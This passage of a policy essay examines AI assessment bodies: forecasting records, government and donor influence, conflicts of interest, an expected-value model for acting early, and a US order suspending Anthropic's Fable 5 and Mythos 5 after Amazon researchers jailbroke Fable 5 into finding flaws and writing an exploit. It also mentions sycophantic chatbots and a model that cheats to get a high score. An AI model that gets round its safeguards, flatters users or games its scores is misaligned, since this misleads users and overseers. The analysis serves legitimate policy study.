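| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Their financial interest in sounding optimistic was therefore a poor reason to ignore them.

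Todd gives two reasons for being too cautious. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. An advance that raises a model's score from 2 to 4 per cent may raise a score of 10 per cent to 20, not 12.

These results come from one unusually fast period, so the errors are not independent. Anyone who expected slower progress would have been wrong on nearly every question about AI's abilities, and a slowdown in 2027 could make the same people look too optimistic. Todd also chose the questions and was one of the forecasters.

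Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence because they may all be extrapolating from the same trend. In the IPCC's terms, a survey in which most experts give similar answers shows high agreement but may provide only limited evidence. An assessment that quotes a survey should report how the same group's earlier forecasts turned out.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have done better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and that this makes the lack of economic disruption more puzzling.

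Hinton made the opposite error about jobs. In 2016 he predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years, but hospitals still employ them, and projections show their numbers growing. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's explanation that hospitals order more scans as AI makes them cheaper to interpret. He had also taken a former student, who did nothing but read scans, as a model of the whole profession. Townhall, an American conservative site, uses the mistake to argue against regulating AI. But a wrong forecast about jobs is weak evidence on whether AI needs safeguards against misuse. The mistake is more relevant to labour-market forecasts, which require knowledge of an occupation as well as of AI.

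Assessors may soon get many of their forecasts from AI. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but had doubted a year earlier that they could compete with the best human forecasters. The agents are much cheaper than a team of superforecasters, which can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question. Matching superforecasters is less impressive on questions about AI, because they were among the people who most underestimated its progress.

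Governments also need answers to conditional questions, such as how a new testing requirement would change the number of serious incidents. When the institute tried conditional questions about a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialists expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

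## How governments and funders shape an assessment

Experts settle the wording of an AI assessment among themselves, but governments and donors make many of the other decisions about it. They choose its subjects and authors, pay for it, staff its secretariat and set its deadline. Some assessments also need governments' approval before publication. A government can influence an assessment at any of these points without changing its findings.

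### Subjects outside the mandate

The UN's scientific panel on AI may not cover military subjects. Negotiators at the UN General Assembly tightened this limit as they revised the panel's founding resolution in the summer of 2025. The second revised draft, from June, mentioned only that the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that promised the panel, dealt with the non-military domain. The third draft, dated 24 June, applied the limit to the resolution itself. By 17 July the fourth draft had extended it to "the activities of the Panel", and the final resolution kept that wording.

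The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists non-state groups' misuse of biological and chemical technologies among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. Because of the ban, it doesn't consider military use. But a model that can help a terrorist group produce a pathogen can give the same help to an army laboratory, which would also have trained staff, equipment and money. Trials with novices show little about how much such a laboratory would gain, and the panel isn't allowed to take up the question.

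Governments discuss AI weapons in separate UN talks. They have put off a decision on regulating these weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and Russia's UN ambassador sees no reason for further limits on military AI. The panel can't prepare an assessment for those talks. The International AI Safety Report is less restricted because no UN resolution governs it, and its 2026 edition has a section on biological and chemical risks. Neither that report nor the panel's has a chapter on military AI.

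Bengio and colleagues themselves decided, after what they describe as extensive consultation, to drop bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. They argued that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier of AI, where uncertainty is high, and that the UN panel would cover the wider subjects. They also cited the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit and which singled out frontier risks. But the declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy, so it would have supported a broader report too.

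That division of labour works only if the panel covers them. Its report has chapters on human rights and the environment but gives copyright little attention. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, notes that the panel mentions copyright claims only as an obstacle to developing AI capacity around the world. A government weighing writers' claims against AI developers would therefore get little help from either 2026 report.

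### Choosing the members

The General Assembly told the UN Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 members for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. There were more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to the news agency AP (2026). In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Secretary-General António Guterres described the panel as the first "fully independent" global scientific body on AI.

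The UN General Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but when it appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so 61 per cent of the membership voted for the appointments.

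The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of the panel's members was not transparent. The panel can't make rules, so the charge of overreach is exaggerated. Her complaint about the selection is stronger, because the three bodies that reviewed the candidates all have AI programmes and may benefit from the panel's conclusions.

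Despite American opposition, the panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both from American universities. It also includes two Chinese experts, and the Assembly allows no more than two members from any country.

Governments voted on the 40 names as a single list. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated, because it believed he had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. It couldn't vote against him alone, so it abstained.

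Several governments made requests of the new members at the meeting. China asked them to make capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure, a "core issue". Britain asked them to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The panel's first report discusses unequal capacity at length, though that may reflect the evidence rather than China's request. After the report came out, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method.

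### Donors and members' interests

The UN General Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. Its resolution asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions, which had to be public. The panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private American donor, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. Spain also helped lead the negotiations that created the panel and offered to host its first in-person meeting.

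Tucker and colleagues object that the panel names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate money from help in kind. They stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. But readers can't tell how much the panel depends on any one donor. If the four donors gave equal shares, losing one would cost the panel a quarter of its donations, whereas a donor that supplied 80 per cent could probably stop the work by withdrawing. Tucker and colleagues recommend a pooled fund, so that no government's money pays for a particular report.

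The Safety Report depends more visibly on one government. The International AI Safety Report team acknowledges that Britain commissioned the report and provides much of its secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Britain could probably end the series by withdrawing, but suppressing a published edition would be much harder because an open licence lets anyone copy the text.

In September 2026, the *Byline Times* investigation *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties give readers a reason to check the panel's passages about those companies, though they don't show that anyone influenced a finding. For example, the panel's box on cybersecurity relied on Anthropic's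 own account of its model, but that choice could just as easily reflect haste.

Candidates for the panel had to disclose all their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they were nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. As UN experts on mission, they also promise not to accept instructions from any government or other source, but a member can keep that promise and still own shares in an AI company. Tucker and colleagues compare the rules at three other bodies:

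| Body | Who learns about members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | The public, through a searchable database of individual forms |
| World Health Organization | Readers and participants, through disclosures ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence |
| UN panel on AI | The UN; the panel's first report contained no declarations |

A recent dispute at the IPCC shows the weakness of confidential disclosure. *The Guardian* and other news organisations examined the 223 lead authors in the working group on cutting emissions. They found 20 cases that raised strong concerns about conflicts of interest, 11 of them involving authors linked to Saudi Arabia, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. One author works for the oil company Saudi Aramco, but the IPCC lists his affiliation as Imperial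 College London, where he is an honorary fellow. In March 2026 the IPCC's committee had reported no conflicts among authors working on the next assessment.

Bosmann-Delzon reports in *En el IPCC, el regalo envenenado del petróleo malasio para una copresidenta* that in 2024 a co-chair of the same working group received an environmental prize from a fund created by Shell, Petronas and ExxonMobil. Earlier winners had received 500,000 ringgit, about €109,000. A form that asked only about employers would not reveal such a prize.

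Neither investigation showed that a conflict of interest had changed the IPCC's text, which its authors are still writing. But the UN panel has a similar weakness. No more than two of its members may share an affiliation, and that limit is easy to get around if a member can list an honorary university post instead of a company job. If the declarations were public, outsiders could check them against other records.

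Publishing members' declarations of interest could also protect them from unfair suspicion. In its discussion of open-source AI, the panel mentions GigaChat, a model from Russia's state-owned Sberbank, and cites a company blog for it. The panel also mentions models from Europe, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so including GigaChat may not be unusual. If the declarations were public, readers could check whether any member had an interest in one of the models.

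Disclosure alone doesn't stop a member from influencing a passage about their employer. Tucker and colleagues therefore want a standing committee that can require members to withdraw from particular decisions. Such withdrawals would be practical for the UN panel. If the four members with main jobs at large American technology firms all withdrew from a decision, 36 would remain, and the four could still answer factual questions.

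### The secretariat and the calendar

Governments wanted the UN to help the panel with administration but stay out of its scientific work. According to Oweke, they also did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN bodies. Oweke attributes this to UN bodies competing for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes giving governments self-serving advice. The office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway, and its staff also raise money for the panel.

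The panel has some protection because three people from United Nations University who help draft its texts answer to the panel, not to the office, on content. The panel describes no such arrangement for its nine rapporteurs, who come from UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and other UN bodies.

The panel thinks AI developers, governments and scientists need more sustained discussions, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for holding them. This recommendation needs more scrutiny than a finding in which the UN has no stake, because the UN would gain from it and UN staff supported the report. It may still be good advice, since almost every country belongs to the UN. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and the secretariat, partly because the office has its own policy aims.

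A related problem is that the Safety Report has to judge evidence from an organisation that employs most of its secretariat. Nine of the secretariat's 14 members work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models itself. The other five work at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

Diplomats also set the timetable. The panel's first report had to be ready for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026. The members took office on 12 February, so they had less than five months to organise themselves and publish. The deadline guaranteed an audience of governments but left little time for outside experts to check the text. The Safety Report's main editions have also come out shortly before international AI summits.

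The panel could face more pressure in 2027, when it plans to publish its first comprehensive report. Governments will then be preparing to consider the panel's future. In its 82nd session, which opens that September, the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues, although the current members' terms run until February 2029. Members would therefore have a reason to avoid offending large states, even if no state threatened them.

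Governments can also influence the panel in less visible ways. The co-chairs can meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views, and the panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". If the panel published each request and how it responded, outsiders could see who was shaping its agenda.

### Line-by-line approval

Government delegates approve an IPCC summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present. Each line needs general agreement among the 195 member countries, so a determined delegation can hold up a sentence until the others accept a change. The authors can refuse wording that the report's chapters don't support.

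Governments find it hard to insert a false statement into an assessment, but they can weaken a true one. Suppose a draft AI assessment included the statement that governments can't rely on companies' own safety tests. A country with large AI companies might agree only to say that some tests have limitations. Both statements could be true, but the second gives a reader much less reason to act.

In return, governments commit themselves to the result. A country that has agreed to every line can't easily dismiss the science afterwards, and IPCC reports underpin the UN's climate negotiations. Oweke argues that balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility has made collective action possible on climate change and biodiversity. Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem. The approval process is also slow, and Oweke notes that it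 has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

The AI assessment bodies avoid the approval procedure partly because it is slow. Six months of approval would take up half of an annual cycle, and the newest models would change before it ended. Richer countries also opposed any channel through which governments might influence the UN panel, and the Safety Report's writers have full discretion over its text. Politics is another reason, since under a rule of general agreement the United States could have blocked the summary of a panel whose members it had voted against.

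Governments are not committed to the findings of a report they have not approved. For example, the United States backed the 2025 Safety Report and commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the final version, and it is not on the list of countries that nominated advisers. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general rather than objecting to anything in the report.

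The report lost little American expertise, since its writers include researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several large American companies reviewed the drafts. But the US government, which has the most power over the companies the report discusses, no longer supports it. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers.

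Governments could have a smaller, less risky role. They might agree on the questions at the start and comment publicly on a draft, but have no veto over the answers. This would give them a stake in the result without letting them weaken its wording. Politics would still influence the assessment, because the choice of questions also affects what readers take from it.

### Whether topics and definitions are political

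The UN panel calls its mandate non-political and promises a balanced analysis, which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". A panel could meet that standard on every subject it covered and still choose subjects that favoured one side.

McNeil argues that since 2019 the UN has treated the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and has asked only how more countries can take part. One example is a Global AI Fund, which McNeil describes as the panel's proposed answer to unequal access. If the dominant technology firms supplied the fund's computing power, models and expertise, poorer countries would get more AI but would still depend on those firms. Even a data centre built by a local company may run on Nvidia chips and American cloud services.

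The panel recognises this danger and warns that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over those models. The panel and McNeil therefore agree on many of the facts, but they disagree about whether wider access should come before redistributing control. Research can show how dependent a country would become, but not how much dependence is worth accepting for better health care. Proposing a fund also fits awkwardly with a mandate not to prescribe policy.

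Salvaggio finds politics in the panel's definition of AI, and compares it with earlier ones:

| Definition | How it treats people and purposes |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Systems have "human-defined objectives", and people design their level of autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit", with no mention of people or design |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The same objectives, but the reference to design returns |
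| UN panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives, design or people |

Salvaggio argues that a definition that leaves out developers makes it easier for governments to overlook who is responsible for harm. The panel leaves them out elsewhere in the report too, for instance when it writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", although companies trained those chatbots and chose to release them. Salvaggio links the wording to Bengio's concern with AI systems that act in ways their designers don't expect, and thinks such warnings help the industry by making its products sound powerful.

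The criticism of individual sentences is persuasive. A minister who reads that chatbots developed a fault may look for a technical repair and never ask whether companies profit from it. The criticism of the definition is weaker. The EU also left out "human-defined" objectives, and its AI Act still places duties on developers. The older wording would fit badly with a model that cheats to get a high score, since nobody gave it that objective. The OECD had also removed the reference to people from its definition in November 2023, almost two years before the panel existed, so Bengio's influence can't explain the whole trend. Salvaggio also acknowledges that, in one part of its report, the panel identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

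The panel's claim to neutrality is most convincing when people with opposite aims could accept its statements. Supporters and opponents of AI in schools can agree on how many pupils use it. They are less likely to agree that unequal use is a "divide", because the word implies that people who use AI less are worse off. The panel could keep the statistic and say openly that it regards wider use as desirable.

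### When findings meet other priorities

The first full Safety Report came out about two weeks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios (2025). He also argued that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won’t Join International Treaty* reports. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. Britain, which had commissioned the Safety Report, did not sign either.

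A government could accept every finding in the Safety Report and still refuse to sign a declaration because it thinks the benefits of faster development outweigh the risks. An assessment can better inform that choice but can't show that it is wrong.

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In July, the UN panel had found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI were lacking, and had warned that the gap between AI's abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel's statements fall well short of predicting that AI will destroy humanity, but they show that there is some evidence for the concern.

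Later that month, Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). At a Security Council meeting, the American representative opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of using monopoly to protect their technological lead. The panel published its brief on loss of control the same month, but evidence about the technology could not settle this dispute because it was about who should govern AI.

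Trump's tone then changed. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, which the *Washington Examiner* reported would be called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

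The position in these later remarks is that AI carries some risk but competition comes first. More evidence of danger might not change that position. Evidence on how much particular safeguards slow developers down would be more relevant, and an assessment body could review it without recommending a policy.

A government that rejects international oversight may also act forcefully on its own. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise the suspension because officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion, without a process set out in law.

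In November governments disagreed over the UN panel itself. Russia proposed a resolution supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. A committee of the General Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 57. 72news.ru reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, reports 47. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, and the United States and the European Union objected.

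Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, called the text "depoliticised", CNews reports. But he said Western countries disliked that it also dealt with sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. EU countries had welcomed the panel's members in February, so they probably objected to the resolution, not the panel. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

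## Deciding before the evidence is complete

The two assessment bodies describe the evidence dilemma differently. Bengio and colleagues warn that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. In its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions only the risk that, by the time policymakers have the evidence they need for a decision, "it might be too late". A minister who read only the panel's summary might think that acting early carries no risk.

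### A simple calculation

Suppose a risk is real with probability *p*. If it is real, it will cause harm *H* unless the government adopts a measure that costs *C* and eliminates the risk. The government can act today or wait for a study that will settle whether the risk is real. If the risk is real, a share *d* of the harm will occur during the wait.

Acting now costs *C* in either case. Waiting costs nothing if the risk turns out not to be real. If it is real, the government suffers *d* × *H* and then has to pay *C* anyway. The expected costs are:

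acting now = C

waiting = p × (d × H + C)

Acting now is therefore cheaper when

p × d × H > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the harm to expect during the wait. The right side is the money the government can expect to waste on a measure nobody needed. With *p* = 0.1, *H* = 100 and *C* = 1, the better choice depends on how much of the harm comes early:

| Share of the harm during the wait | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
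|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.6 | Wait |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.1 | Act now |

The break-even point is 9 per cent. Waiting can be right even when the harm would be 100 times the cost of preventing it, so somebody who wants action now has to show both that the risk is enormous and that a good part of the harm could occur before the study is finished.

The probability of harm, *p*, matters just as much. If 10 per cent of the harm would occur during the wait, acting now is better only when *p* is above about 9 per cent. Two experts who agreed about everything else but put the risk at 5 and 15 per cent would give a government opposite advice.

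Governments can also make early action cheaper by choosing measures they can cancel. If a government could cancel the measure after paying only half its cost once the study showed there was no risk, the expected waste would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. Acting now would then be better even if only 5 per cent of the harm came during the wait, because the expected harm from waiting would be 0.5.

### When the study is about an old model

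The example so far assumes that the study settles the question. In AI, evidence takes so long to reach governments that a study may cover a model the developer has already replaced. If only half of all studies still apply when they arrive, a government will on average have to wait for two. Each wait allows 5 per cent of the harm, so the government should expect to suffer 10 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, acting now becomes the better choice.

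Reassuring results go out of date faster than alarming ones. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, can't show that models released since then are safe. If it had found a large effect, more capable successors would probably have had one too, unless their developers had added better safeguards. A government that wants proof of safety may therefore never get it, since each new model has to be assessed again.

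### How much evidence regulation needs

Some people want strong evidence before governments regulate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, in September 2024, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. That year Bommasani and colleagues, mostly academic researchers, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policies that would commit governments heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. A rule aimed at the wrong risk uses up legislators' and regulators' limited time.

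*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Researchers have more evidence on harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and companies choose what to disclose. A lack of evidence may therefore mean only that nobody has looked, or that those who looked did not disclose what they found. The paper also points out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. These cases show that such calls can be insincere, but they don't show that the calls are wrong in the case of AI.

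Others want rules that produce the missing evidence. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) recommends encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, monitoring harms after release and protecting outside researchers who test models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, makes similar proposals. It also accepts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. California's disclosure law, SB 53, followed a few months later.

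Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the kind of calculation above. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They prefer measures that would help whether or not the worst fears are justified, above all those that build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. One reason is that a request to an AI model often doesn't reveal the user's intent. A persuasive email may be for marketing or fraud, so the best defences may be email filters and trained staff. They also worry that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

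### What the disagreement is about

These positions overlap more than the debate suggests. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell think the first aim of regulation should be to find and study risks. Their 15 proposals include incident reporting, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers, much like those in the *Science* article. Narayanan signed that article, and he and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor were all in the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. People who largely accept the same summary of the evidence can therefore still disagree about what to do with it.

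Each position stresses a different part of the calculation:

| Position | Main concern | Preferred first step |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence before regulation | Paying for measures that turn out to be useless (*C*) | More research |
| High standards favour inaction | Underestimating a risk because nobody has studied it (*p*) | Rules that uncover and investigate risks |
| Rules that produce evidence | Long waits for poor information (*d*) | Disclosure, testing and incident reports |
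| Resilience | Heavy damage when something goes wrong (*H*) | Better defences outside the AI model |

Most of these first steps are compatible, and a government could take all of them. The main dispute is over what to do in the meantime about a severe but poorly understood risk, especially whether to restrict a model that people already use. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a lot of persuading to support a restriction, because it does needless harm if the danger is imaginary. Someone who fears irreversible damage may accept that possibility. More disclosure would give both sides better information, but it would not settle how much of the remaining doubt to tolerate.

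### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models without publishing its evidence. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it.

On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was on a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

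At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

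On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### The evidence the government cited

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) by Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter. This risk, not the jailbreak, was his stated reason. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he relied on a rule about such users and on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence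 uses the models made possible.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence, and that this concerned a possible jailbreak. Officials and journalists have given other explanations too:

| Concern | Where it comes from | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users could get round Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon's researchers | Descriptions of their report by Anthropic and an outside expert |
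| Foreign military intelligence could use the models | Lutnick's letter | No details of a particular threat |
| A China-linked group had already used Mythos | Press reports | Accounts from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic did not take the problem seriously | Unnamed officials | Conflicting accounts from the two sides |

The third concern comes from the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Herrera and Nolan add that officials had suspected a South Korean telecommunications firm with access to Mythos of having ties to China. The firm named in press reports said there was no basis for the suspicion. Herrera and Nolan also cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is correct, Amazon's finding may have prompted the order but been only part of the reason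 for it.

The jailbreak alone would not explain the order. Amazon had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from organisations that already had a version with fewer safeguards. Fear of foreign intelligence services explains the withdrawal better. But the rule Lutnick used applies to particular countries, and his order covered foreign nationals from every country, including America's allies.

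### Who assessed the jailbreak

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials told Fox Business that this workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

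Anthropic tested that claim by giving other models the same work. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted its product back on sale. But it named the models, and anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat the test.

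Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with their findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Reuters. It is unclear how many of them had read the report, so the letter is better evidence about their view of the policy than about the jailbreak.

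The government's own assessment is harder to trace. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the original safeguards and an improved version, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. When Lutnick restored limited access to Mythos 5, he wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he again cited an evaluation when he lifted the controls. Neither evaluation appears to be public, nor does any assessment from before the order.

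Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for this information on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked who had carried out the technical evaluations, what facts the fear of military-intelligence use was based on, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They requested a reply by 26 June, but none seems to be public.

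A court might have forced the government to defend its decision. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. It had a serious case, since the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

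### Was the order justified?

Speed alone doesn't make the order unreasonable. Suppose officials thought on 12 June that there was an even chance of a serious risk. With the same values as before (*H* = 100 and *C* = 1), acting at once would be better if waiting let more than 1 per cent of the harm occur. Attackers can do a lot of damage with a new hacking tool in a few days, and the government could reverse the order, as it did.

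But officials could have learned a good deal in a few hours by giving Amazon's prompts to other models. Anthropic was already telling them that those models could do the same things. Few people seem to have known the method, so attackers were unlikely to use it that afternoon.

The calculation also assumes that the measure removes the risk. If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of the risk from the jailbreak, because attackers could get the same help from models that stayed on the market. The jailbreak would then not justify the order, whatever the value of *p*. The case for keeping Mythos 5 from foreign intelligence services could be much stronger, since Anthropic describes the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. Outsiders can't judge that case without seeing the evidence.

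An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none surpassed Mythos. This answers the charge of singling out Anthropic, but it does not address the finding that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon had made Fable 5 do.

People who want strong evidence before regulation would find plenty to criticise in the order. It also offers little support to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who want regulation to bring evidence into the open. They are mainly concerned about what companies hide, but here the government withheld its reasons.

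The case is more awkward for those who favour rules that produce evidence. Anthropic said that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. They had found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities), and the company had warned that narrower ones probably existed. Amazon then found something of the kind Anthropic had predicted, and the government treated it as an emergency. The testers had produced evidence, but nobody had agreed what finding would be bad enough to justify withdrawing the model.

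Supporters of resilience can point out that the order also took a tool away from defenders. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the government should focus on making computer systems more secure, because people or AI will eventually find their flaws. But the administration official who spoke to Axios also made a resilience argument, that models as capable as Mythos should go through the government first so that national security agencies could strengthen their defences. A temporary restriction may be worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair their systems. The government has not shown how much they repaired in those 18 days, when many could not use the model.

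### Setting the threshold in advance

No assessment body could have advised on a decision that officials made in a day. But experts can help governments decide beforehand what evidence would justify a restriction.

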